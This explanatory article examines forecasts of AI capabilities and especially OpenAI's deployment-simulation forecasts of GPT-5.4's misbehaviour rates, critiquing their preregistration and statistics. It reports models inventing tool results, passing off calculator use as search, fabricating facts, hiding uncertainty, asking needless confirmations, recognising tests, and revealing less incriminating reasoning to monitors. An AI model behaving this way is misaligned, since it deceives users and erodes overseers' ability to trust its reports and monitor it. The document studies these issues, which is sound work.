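A back-test hides outcomes from the fitting procedure but not necessarily from the researchers who designed it. It is at best a blind prediction, and it is an open one unless the researchers settle every choice before they look at the hidden scores. Ruan and colleagues used three capability measures partly because three gave the best predictions in most of their experiments. After seeing results, they also moved the line between weak and strong models for the arithmetic tasks, though they did so because the original line made prediction too easy.

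The researchers also published results for one to four measures and for many positions of the line. Their method beat training compute as a predictor in most of these versions, so tuning probably doesn't explain all of its success. The 20 later models still provide better evidence, because the researchers could not have chosen a method in May 2024 for how well it fitted those models. The leaderboard test belongs with the back-tests even though it came later, because the researchers fitted new formulas for it.

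According to a changelog, Ruan and colleagues fixed a minor issue in July 2024 that slightly changed their numerical results. Some of the 20 models may already have been public by then, so a careful reader would compare the May formulas with the later ones. Four months is also a short time, and the new models resembled the old ones. The researchers mostly studied models with simple prompts, and they leave further training and the use of more computation when answering to future work.

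### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Other public forecasts concern the best score any model will reach by a certain date. *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, included a forecast of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software. The best score when the forecast was made was 72%. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the best actual score was 74.5%, so the forecast was 10.5 points too high. A forecast of no change would have been 2.5 points too low.

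Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters in a survey were also too high on this test, with a median of 88% for the end of 2025 against an actual 81%. But they underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. A researcher at METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, made new forecasts on 14 January 2026. By the following month, the researcher wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the software engineering forecasts already felt "much too conservative". Because the errors go in both directions, forecasters can't correct them by adding or subtracting a few points.

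*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) is closer to Ruan and colleagues' approach, since it predicts one benchmark from another. It fits a straight line to the scores of 34 models, with a cut-off in March 2026. The line predicts a model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, as 46.4 plus 0.513 times its SWE-bench Verified score. One of five models released in April, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, scored 2.9 points above the line.

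That error is small, but the test was easy to pass. The line's 95% prediction interval is 16.2 points either way, so for a model with 80% on SWE-bench Verified, the interval runs from about 71% to a perfect score. The paper also appeared in May, so unless someone recorded the line publicly in March, readers have to trust that nobody adjusted it after seeing the April scores, most of which would have come from the developers.

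### Whether a smooth loss predicts particular abilities

The main objection to forecasts like OpenAI's is that loss may fall smoothly while individual abilities do not follow it. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on loss and task performance and found that a linear trend fit closely in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise describes how models improve steadily with scale on some tasks, level off on others and get worse on others still.

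*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models* (2024) attributes part of the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong answer 15%, while a larger model gives them 30% and 35%. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but chooses the wrong one.

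OpenAI's results fit the objection fairly well. HumanEval avoids this difficulty because models write their own answers. OpenAI also measured success over many attempts and left out the hardest problems, but its forecast was still wrong for one group of problems. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) used a similarly fine measure, and its HumanEval forecast was less accurate for one series of models than for another, though predicting each problem separately helped. For problems that small models rarely solve, it estimated success from the loss on the correct answer. The slope of that relation was almost the same for both series on HumanEval (0.22 and 0.23) but 0.96 on a test about dates. A forecaster who knows the loss would therefore still need to fit the relation separately for each task.

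Ruan and colleagues avoid part of the problem by predicting from other test scores instead of loss. But their forecast of how well models would transcribe words into phonetic symbols did not quite match the results, possibly because none of those other tests covered that skill. They also tried extrapolating from compute within a single model family, which is closer to what OpenAI did. In each of the two families they tried, the forecast was accurate for one task and inaccurate for another.

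The 39% figure does not measure how often an advance prediction would succeed. Some nonlinear trends are still predictable, like the S-shaped curves above, and some trends fit well only in hindsight. To find the success rate, a developer would have to register forecasts for many tasks before training and publish all of them, including the failures.

Loss is a better guide to capabilities when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same loss then have similar capabilities, even if their size and architecture differ. OpenAI trained its small models by the same method as GPT-4, so it probably came close to meeting this condition, which may be why its coding forecast worked as well as it did. Someone comparing models from different companies can't assume the training data are the same, because each company chooses its own.

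## Forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 concerned scores on fixed tests. How often a chat assistant misbehaves also depends on what people ask it. A company that already runs an assistant can learn this from conversations with its current model. Williams and colleagues used such conversations to forecast how often GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March 2026, would misbehave with ChatGPT users. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, 11 are disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the rest are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

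They call the method *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of users' messages to the previous model, in this case GPT-5.2. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment built to resemble ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
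4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grader's instructions for each kind, and count. If the grader flags 36.5 of every 100,000 simulated replies as harassment, the forecast is 36.5 per 100,000.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to explain a tax form, got an answer, and then asked it to add up three figures. The simulation keeps both questions and the first answer, has GPT-5.4 reply to the second question, and stops without simulating the user's next message. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

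The grader was another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking. When grading for dishonesty, it also read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The researchers measured the real rates in about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March. The results cover only part of GPT-5.4's use, because the researchers excluded conversations with attached files and those from business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

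OpenAI had already used a pilot version of the method when it released GPT-5.4. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000. OpenAI used these estimates mainly to look for large increases, and said it would have investigated any it found further. All rates below are per 100,000 replies, and the GPT-5.4 forecasts are the blind ones that the researchers froze after revising the method.

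### Two rival forecasts

The first competing method is a baseline that reuses the previous model's rate. GPT-5.2 produced harassment at a rate of 56.0, so the forecast for GPT-5.4 is also 56.0.

The other rival starts from a set of tests that OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts. They are real conversations in which earlier models went wrong, so models fail them far more often than they fail in ordinary use. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe replies to 19% of the harassment prompts. To turn such a score into a forecast, the researchers fitted a line for each category:

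log q = α · log x + β

Here x is the share of unsafe replies to the difficult prompts and q is the rate of such replies in real use. The constants α and β come from three earlier models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers had difficult prompts for only nine categories, all of them disallowed content.

Three points are very few for fitting a line with two constants. The formula is also unreliable for scores near zero. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the prompts about non-violent crime, so the formula gave a forecast of 0.7, but the real rate was 11.4. A different conversion might have been more accurate, and OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average use. Predicting rates more accurately than this formula is therefore a fairly easy test. Comparing the predicted direction of change is a fairer way to assess the difficult prompts because it doesn't need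 the formula.

### How the researchers scored a rate

A forecast of 2 against an outcome of 4 is wrong by a factor of two, and so is a forecast of 200 against 400. But the first miss could easily be chance, and the second almost certainly isn't. For their main tests the researchers therefore used the binomial negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were right:

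loss = −[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)]

N is the number of replies examined, K is the number that show the misbehaviour, and p is the predicted probability that a reply shows it. Each reply that shows the misbehaviour adds −ln p to the loss, which is a large amount if p is very small. Every other reply adds −ln(1 − p), which is tiny if p is small. A lower loss is better, and on average a forecaster gets the lowest loss by giving the true rate, so she has no reason to exaggerate.

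The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was in *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7, GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, and the real rate was 35.2. With N set to 100,000 and K to 35.2, the simulation's loss is:

−[35.2 · ln(0.000017) + 99,964.8 · ln(0.999983)] ≈ 386.6 + 1.7 = 388.3

Forecasting the true rate of 35.2 would still have given a loss of 315.1, because knowing the rate doesn't reveal which replies will misbehave. The simulation's loss was about 73 higher than that. Reusing GPT-5.2's rate gives a loss of 331.8, which is only about 17 higher. The simulation therefore did worse than reusing the old rate by about 56 on these rounded rates, and by 57.0 when Williams and colleagues used unrounded ones.

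### How far one category moves the average

The researchers averaged these differences over all 20 categories. The table shows the largest differences, multiplied by 100,000 to match the calculation above. A positive difference means the simulation did worse than GPT-5.2's old rate.

| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Simulation | Old rate, GPT-5.2 | Difference in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
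| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | +57.0 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 246.8 | 339.0 | 244.0 | +13.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 17.6 | 22.6 | 45.0 | −10.3 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | −97.4 |
| Four other kinds of misalignment | | | | +1.0 |
| All 11 kinds of disallowed content | | | | +0.8 |
| Sum of all 20 | | | | +64.6 |

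The sum of 64.6 gives an average of 3.2 per category. Calculator hacking contributes 57.0 of the sum, and without it the average over the other 19 categories falls to 0.4, close to a tie. Leaving out fabricated facts instead would make the average negative, which would favor the simulation. Leaving out lying about tools would make the simulation look much worse. Because three categories each affect the average this much, it is weak evidence of which method is better in general.

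The 11 kinds of disallowed content hardly affect the result, because the loss gives more weight to common misbehaviour. The simulation's estimate was off by a factor of 3.5 for extremist content and 2.5 for fabricated facts, yet the excess loss was about 2.5 for extremist content and 105 for fabricated facts. This weighting makes statistical sense, since a rare event provides less evidence about its rate, but it does not reflect what a developer should worry about. A company that cares more about extremist content than about fabricated facts would need to weight the categories by harm.

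Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat the old rates on average, but the data do not support this. If each category's difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, an average at least as favourable to the simulation would arise about 66% of the time. The simulation had a lower loss than the difficult prompts on average and in six of nine categories, but the researchers do not count this as a confirmed result because they had corrected an input after seeing the outcomes.

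### Direction of change and correlation

The simulation did better at predicting whether misbehaviour would rise or fall. Across three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), 13 of the rates for disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts correctly predicted seven. The simulation was wrong only about sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

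Extremism accounts for three of the six changes that the difficult prompts missed. Every model scored 100% on the difficult extremism prompts, so they could not show a change. Without extremism, the simulation still leads, but its lead shrinks to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. Harder prompts about extremism might have shown the changes.

In their forum post, Williams and colleagues present the 12 of 13, as a percentage, as a result of their GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 changes come from GPT-5.4, and the other nine come from the retrospective studies of earlier releases. The simulation got all four of the GPT-5.4 changes right, and the difficult prompts got two right. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in 9, about what guessing would achieve.

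The researchers also compared predicted and real rates for all 20 categories in the three releases, 60 pairs in all. On a logarithmic scale the correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean that all the points lie on a straight line. The correlation can be this high even though the simulation failed to beat the old rates, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times more common than others, and they mostly stay that way from one model to the next. Any method that puts invented facts near the top and extremism near the bottom will produce a high correlation. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

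Correlation also doesn't detect a constant bias. Halving every forecast would leave the correlation unchanged on a logarithmic scale, even though every forecast rate would then be too low. The simulation underestimated the rates of 8 of the 11 kinds of disallowed content in GPT-5.4, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety forecast.

OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across releases, so a real rate of 10 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. For GPT-5.4, the old rates also had a median error of about 1.5, and their largest error was a factor of 5, compared with 21 for the simulation.

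The simulation looks better in the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, where it was closer to the real rate than the old rate was in eight. Choosing categories this way favours the simulation, because the old rate is wrong by at least that factor in all 11. A developer also can't choose them before release, because she doesn't yet know which rates will change. She can see where the simulation differs from the old rate. In the published figures, the two differ by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the simulation was closer to the real rate in four of these and further away in the other four.

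### Where the errors came from

To separate errors in copying ChatGPT's environment from errors due to changed conversations, Williams and colleagues later had GPT-5.4 reply again, in simulation, to messages its own users had sent. Any difference between the simulated and real rates then comes from the environment, because the model and the conversations are the same. They compared this simulation with the original one, which had used messages sent to GPT-5.2, to measure the effect of changed conversations. This resembles giving fire modellers the measured burning rate to see which errors remain.

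The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The two errors sometimes partly cancelled, so a forecast could be close for the wrong reasons. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since corrected.

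This may also explain why the simulation was better at directions than at rates. For harassment, the simulated rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Both simulated rates were far too low, but comparing them can still be informative if the environment distorts both models' rates equally. A forecaster could multiply GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of GPT-5.4's simulated rate to GPT-5.2's. That gives 54 for harassment, much closer to 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. However, such a correction is easy to find once the real rates are known, and this one makes the forecast for sexual content worse. To find out whether it helps, someone would have to use it in a forecast for a later model and seal that forecast before the real rates are known.

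Changes in what users ask caused smaller errors, at least between these releases. For the typical category, rates varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have worked better. None of these releases changed ChatGPT radically. If a new model could make purchases for its users, for example, earlier conversations would be a much poorer guide to its behavior.

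Tools are the hardest part of the environment to copy. A programming assistant may read files, run code and send requests over the internet hundreds of times in one task, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage being forecast. In a separate study of about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from the date of the session, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to some network services.

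Another model then saw a real and a simulated ending of each session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the inventing model had no such help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. A rate of 50% would mean the model could not tell them apart. The researchers had tuned both models' instructions over eight rounds, so a new detector might do better. The GPT-5.4 forecast used ChatGPT conversations rather than these sessions, and it had no such simulator.

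OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, used deployment simulation again and called it "still experimental", with estimates that were sometimes significantly biased.

### Looking for new kinds of misbehaviour

A list of 20 categories could miss new kinds of misaligned behaviour, so the researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more, roughly 1 reply in 35,000. An audit of the real conversations found none.

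The threshold follows from the sample size. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new kind of misbehavior that occurred at least 10 times. A kind with a true rate of 0.00286% would occur an average of 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the chance of it occurring fewer than 10 times is about 0.5%. They allowed for up to ten new kinds, so the chance of missing at least one is at most ten times as large, or about 5%.

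This calculation is sound if the audit notices everything that occurs 10 times. If it missed each occurrence independently half the time, it would miss all 10 only about once in 1,000 tries. But the misses are probably not independent, because a grader that mistakes one instance of a new kind of deception for an honest answer will probably make the same mistake with the next.

The direct evidence on this point is thin, consisting of one success with a fairly common misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they later audited a simulation of that release. OpenAI tested a related question on the monitor for its employees' programming agents, by removing one known category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions and checking whether it still flagged such cases. When the correct rating was the second-highest severity level,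 the monitor rated 95% of cases no more than one level too low, but it rated fewer than half correctly. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated at the top two levels, so they could have missed many of those rated too low. The ChatGPT audit is a different system, but this result suggests that perfect detection is an optimistic assumption.

A forecast that no new kind of misalignment will appear is also easy to get right. The researchers know of only one significant new kind in ChatGPT across the GPT-5 releases they studied, so someone who always predicted none would have been wrong once.

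Even perfect detection would not let OpenAI measure the rates of rare disasters. In a billion conversations, a misbehaviour just below the threshold would occur more than 28,000 times. OpenAI also does not expect the simulation before release to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Researchers could deliberately sample more of the dangerous conversations and then correct for this, but they would need some idea of which conversations are dangerous. OpenAI therefore continues to use hostile prompts and targeted tests for such risks.

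### Whether the model could tell it was a test

Replaying real conversations should also reduce evaluation awareness. To check this, Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's replies in ordinary use, in a simulation based on conversations with its own users, and in traditional tests of programming, mathematics and misconduct. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then judged whether each transcript came from a test.

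In each group of traditional tests, the detector labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests. It labelled only 5.38% of the real conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of the simulated ones. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mislabelled came mainly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

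A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought. In tests of misconduct, 1.2% to 26.8% of samples contained a statement that the model was being tested for good behaviour, compared with 0.018% in real use. Broader reasoning about how someone might be checking or grading its work, which the researchers call *metagaming*, appeared in 62% to 76% of those tests and 0.12% of real conversations. The simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures.

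These similar percentages do not prove that a model can't distinguish a simulation from real use. The detector sorted transcripts into tests and ordinary conversations, and it did not see a simulated and a real reply side by side. GPT-5.2 was also continuing conversations that contained its own earlier answers, whereas in a forecast the new model continues another model's answers, which might help it recognize the simulation.

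One reply to Williams and colleagues' forum post suggests that tool errors and other surprises make models suspect they are being tested, both in real use and in simulations. If so, a model could be less suspicious in a simulation with fewer such errors than it is in real use, and that difference would be a flaw in the simulation.

Evidence from outside OpenAI suggests that ordinary tasks are easier to simulate realistically than dangerous ones. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) asked several of Anthropic's Claude models to distinguish simulated programming sessions from real use of the programming assistant Claude Code at the UK's AI Security Institute. When both involved the same everyday tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance. But when the simulated task gave a model an opportunity to sabotage safety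 research, the models could still recognise the test, because few real users ask for such things. Deployment simulation avoids this problem by using only what people have already asked, so a developer learns little from it about situations that have not yet come up.

### What the graders can't see

Accurate forecasts do not guarantee that the graders are right, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the measured rate. If they miss half of all lies in both the simulation and real use, the two rates will still match. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated for its system cards, but acknowledge that these graders can be wrong.

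The problem is most serious for dishonesty, because the graders look for it partly in the chain of thought. For example, they count a claim as fabricated when the model presents it as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The publication Transformer notes that Astra mentioned being tested much more often than Sol did, and that it may have recognized tests even more often than it mentioned them, because it writes down less of its reasoning.

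OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may well behave better, but a model could also receive fewer flags because its reasoning reveals less. Comparing the simulation with real use would not expose this if the monitor missed the same misbehaviour in both.

### A version for outsiders

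Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the GPT-5.4 forecast, because the conversations are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who also worked on the main study, tested a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations and had newer models write a new final reply to each.

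Predictions from the public WildChat conversations were less accurate than those from OpenAI's own data but still useful. In the main study, Williams and colleagues report that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll report that testing with WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, even though the conversations were more than a year older than the model.

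In six categories of misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, Sheahan and Carroll found that forecasts from WildChat had errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Most WildChat conversations are short, and 3% of those in their sample consisted of a single greeting. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, and reduced accuracy much more for concealed uncertainty.

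Sheahan and Carroll then used the method to rank 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as judge. For 11 of the models, they could compare the ranking with one from Petri, an auditing tool developed at Anthropic, and the two agreed almost perfectly. They caution that both methods may be detecting common faults, such as made-up facts, rather than the rare and serious misconduct that Petri targets. They also could not check the ranking against real use, because other companies' conversations are private, as OpenAI's are.

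Readers of the GPT-5.4 study have to trust that nobody on the team looked at the real rates early. An outside forecaster with only WildChat would have no access to those rates. OpenAI would still have to measure and publish them, using its own graders and its own selection of conversations.

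## How the GPT-5.4 result changed as its inputs were revised

The blind forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the second set that OpenAI's researchers registered. Williams and colleagues registered the first on 6 March 2026 with the Open Science Framework, a public website where researchers deposit dated plans. They then changed the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They first looked at the real rates the next day, and later found two mistakes in the rival forecasts.

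An appendix gives the results at each stage. As before, the differences in loss are multiplied by 100,000, and a negative number favours the simulation. A lower p-value means a result so favourable to the simulation would be less likely to arise by chance.

| Version | Kind | Rival forecast | Categories in which the simulation had the lower loss | Average difference in loss | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
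| Registered 6 March | A priori | GPT-5.2's old rates | 11 of 20 | +4.8 | 0.642 |
| | | Difficult prompts | 7 of 9 | −5.8 | 0.135 |
| Registered 20 April | Blind | GPT-5.2's old rates | 12 of 20 | −7.8 | 0.199 |
| | | Difficult prompts | 8 of 9 | −9.2 | 0.0059 |
| Corrected after 21 April | Open | GPT-5.2's old rates | 11 of 20 | +3.2 | 0.657 |
| | | Difficult prompts | 6 of 9 | −6.1 | 0.047 |

The label "a priori" for the March forecasts depends on a slightly uncertain date. Williams and colleagues state that they registered the forecasts before the release, but Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 was rolling out on Thursday 5 March, a day earlier. According to 9to5Mac (2026), OpenAI described the model as "rolling out gradually" that day, which may explain the mismatch. The exact day makes little difference because the researchers counted only conversations from 12 March onwards, none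 of which existed when they registered the forecasts.

The April forecasts are blind rather than a priori, because the conversations that the researchers would count had ended on 26 March.

The last version is open in an unusual way. The researchers knew the real rates when they changed the rival forecasts, but they left the simulation's own forecasts as they were in April.

### What the April amendment changed

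Williams and colleagues changed the simulation to make it more realistic, which gave new predictions for the 20 categories. They did not change the list of categories, the measurement window, the hypotheses, the scoring rule or the statistical tests.

Leaving any of the fixed items open could have changed the conclusion. The simulation would have beaten the old rates if the comparison had dropped fabricated facts or counted categories instead of averaging losses. A different two weeks might have produced different real rates.

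Outsiders can use OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4, dated 5 March, to see roughly how far the predictions moved. It contains forecasts for the 11 kinds of disallowed content, taken from a simulation that OpenAI ran before release, though they may not exactly match the figures registered the next day. The April forecasts were closer to the real rates in eight of the 11 categories. For sexual content, the forecast rose from 47.1 per 100,000 replies to 92.1, against a real rate of 110.2. For harassment, it fell from 46.6 to 36.5, further from the real rate of 63.4.

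Some of this movement may not come from a better simulation. GPT-5.2's rate for sexual content is about 59.5 in the system card but 88.7 in the paper. GPT-5.2 was an existing model, so a change in the simulation of GPT-5.4 can't account for that difference. The researchers may have drawn a different sample of conversations or used a revised grader, but neither publication explains which. The list of what the amendment left unchanged also omits the graders' instructions, although the method calls for fixing them before release.

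### How the sign-flip test works

The p-values come from an *exact sign-flip test*. For each category, the researchers subtract the rival's loss from the simulation's loss. If neither method were better, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. So they keep the sizes of the differences and try every possible combination of plus and minus signs. The p-value is the fraction of combinations whose average is at least as favourable to the simulation as the real average. The test is "exact" because it covers every combination rather than a random sample.

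Suppose there are four categories, with differences of −6, −3, −1 and +2. They add up to −8. (Sums work as well as averages here, because the number of categories never changes.) Four differences allow 16 combinations of signs, and three of them give −8 or less:

- −6, −3, −1, −2, which add up to −12
- −6, −3, +1, −2, which add up to −10
- −6, −3, −1, +2, the real result, which add up to −8

The p-value is 3/16, or about 0.19. Even if the simulation had won all four categories, the p-value would have been 1/16, or about 0.06, so four categories can never give a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

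Nine categories allow 512 combinations of plus and minus signs, and 20 allow just over a million. The April p-value of 0.0059 against the difficult prompts is 3/512, and the final 0.047 is 24/512. Readers can check the 24 by hand, because Williams and colleagues published the nine final differences. The simulation lost three categories, by 5.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and won the others by between 0.9 and 20.9. A combination is at least as favourable as the real one if the differences with a plus sign add up to no more than the three losses, about 6.1. Exactly 24 combinations meet this condition, and 26 would have put the p-value above 0.05.

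The test is one-sided, so only a difference in the simulation's favour can produce a low p-value. The p-values of 0.642 and 0.657 are above 0.5 because the average in those versions favoured the old rates. They do not show that the two methods are equally good.

The number of categories limits the test more than the number of conversations. Counting 700,000 conversations makes the real rates more precise, but the comparison with difficult prompts still rests on nine differences. The test also treats those differences as independent, which they probably aren't, because all the forecasts came from one simulated environment and a flaw in it could skew several of them in the same direction. If so, a lucky result is more likely than the p-value implies. All the categories also come from a single release, so even a very low p-value would be weak evidence that the simulation would forecast the next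 one more accurately than the difficult prompts.

### Two corrections after the outcomes were known

In one of the mistakes, the researchers copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of the measured 267.7. The simulation's forecast of 127.2 was closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 322.3 than the wrong baseline was, but much further from it than the correct baseline.

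This number accounts for the whole change in the comparison with the old rates. The simulation's loss for fabricated facts is about 121 lower than the baseline's when the baseline is 74, and about 100 higher when it is 267.7. Spread over the 20 categories, that difference of 221 adds 11.1 to April's average of −7.8, which gives the final +3.2, allowing for rounding. The p-value rose from 0.199 to 0.657, although the simulation had not changed.

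The same arithmetic affects how much credit the April amendment deserves. The average moved from +4.8 in March to −7.8 in April, but the size of the improvement depends on whether the March registration already contained the wrong rate, which Williams and colleagues do not say. If it did, the correct March average is about 15.9, and the new simulation improved it by 12.7. If the error first appeared in April, the March average is still 4.8, and the improvement was only 1.6. In both cases the April forecasts did better than the March ones, but neither set beat the old rates on average. The researchers could settle the question without new data by scoring the March forecasts against the corrected rivals.

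The other mistake was in the code that turned scores on difficult prompts into predicted rates. The code did not correctly implement the formula the researchers had registered. After they fixed it, the rival forecasts improved. The simulation's average lead shrank from 9.2 to 6.1, and it won six of the nine categories instead of eight.

Both corrections made the simulation look worse because they improved the baselines it was compared with. Errors in a baseline tend to make the new method look better, since an error usually makes a forecast less accurate. Researchers also have more reason to check their own method than a baseline they hope to beat. A team could guard against this by having someone with no stake in the new method prepare the baseline, or at least check it before registration.

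### Why a p-value of 0.047 does not confirm the hypothesis

The final p-value against the difficult prompts is below 0.05, yet Williams and colleagues write that the result "should not be described as confirmatory". A p-value measures how often chance would produce such a favourable result, assuming the researchers would have run the same analysis whatever the data showed. Here they corrected the analysis after seeing the data, and the p-value can't account for the mistakes they might have looked for, or left uncorrected, if the results had been different.

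The result arguably deserves to be taken more seriously than this label suggests. Deliberate tuning seems unlikely, because the researchers had registered the formula in advance, which left them little choice about what the corrected code should do, and the correction hurt their own method. But 0.047 is so close to the threshold that another small correction could push the p-value above it. This was also the secondary of two hypotheses the researchers tested, and a reader who halves the threshold to allow for both tests would require a p-value below 0.025.

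The April p-value of 0.0059 would pass that stricter test, but it doesn't confirm the result either, because the simulation was compared with a faulty baseline. The March forecasts are the most likely to have been made without knowledge of the outcome, and they did not significantly beat either baseline. None of the three versions combines forecasts fixed in advance, correct baselines and a significant result.

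OpenAI's announcement of the research describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered. It does not mention the April revision, the later corrections, or that the predictions failed to beat the old rates on average. "Pre-registered" is accurate, since the researchers registered the April forecasts before looking at the real rates. But many readers will take it to mean that the researchers filed a single set of forecasts before the release.

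### Whether it is enough not to have looked

By 20 April, the public had been using GPT-5.4 for more than six weeks. The researchers worked at the company that ran it and could use the model, read complaints online, and talk to colleagues who watched for problems in ChatGPT. From sources like these, a forecaster could learn that a model had been inventing facts more often than the last one, even without seeing a table of rates.

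Williams and colleagues state that nobody on the team inspected the outcomes used for validation until 21 April, and that they extracted the data only after the measurement window had closed. This leaves open whether anyone on the team knew something else about how GPT-5.4 was behaving. They also call the counted conversations a "validation split", which suggests that they divided a larger set. They don't say what was in the rest or whether anyone had looked at it.

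The forecasts' large misses on calculator hacking and fabricated facts are evidence that the team did not know the real rates, since anyone tuning the simulation to known rates would have fixed those first. A vaguer hint about the rates could still have influenced which parts of the simulation the researchers chose to fix. The forecast for violent wrongdoing changed from 22.9 in the system card to 15.9 in April, which matched the real rate exactly. With 20 categories, one such match could easily be luck, but an outsider cannot tell whether it was.

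A company could keep its forecasters from seeing its data, as the Dalmarnock organisers did with the Edinburgh modellers. It could also let outsiders check some of the other things they now have to take on trust.

| What an outsider has to take on trust | What would make it checkable |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody on the team saw the real rates before 21 April | A separate group holds the conversations and keeps a log of who opens them |
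| Nobody on the team had heard how the model was behaving | The team files its final forecasts before release |
| The team changed the simulation only to make it more realistic | A dated history of the changes, with the effect of each on forecasts for older models |
| The graders and the sampling rules stayed the same | The team deposits the instructions and code when it registers the forecasts |
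| The published rates are correct | An outside auditor grades a sample of the conversations on the company's premises |

Some of these measures are inexpensive. A company that wants to keep its graders' instructions secret can publish a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that anyone can compute from the text and that is different if even one letter changes. If the company later shows the instructions to an auditor, the auditor can use the hash to confirm that they are the originals. The outside grading would be more expensive and would need safeguards for users' privacy.

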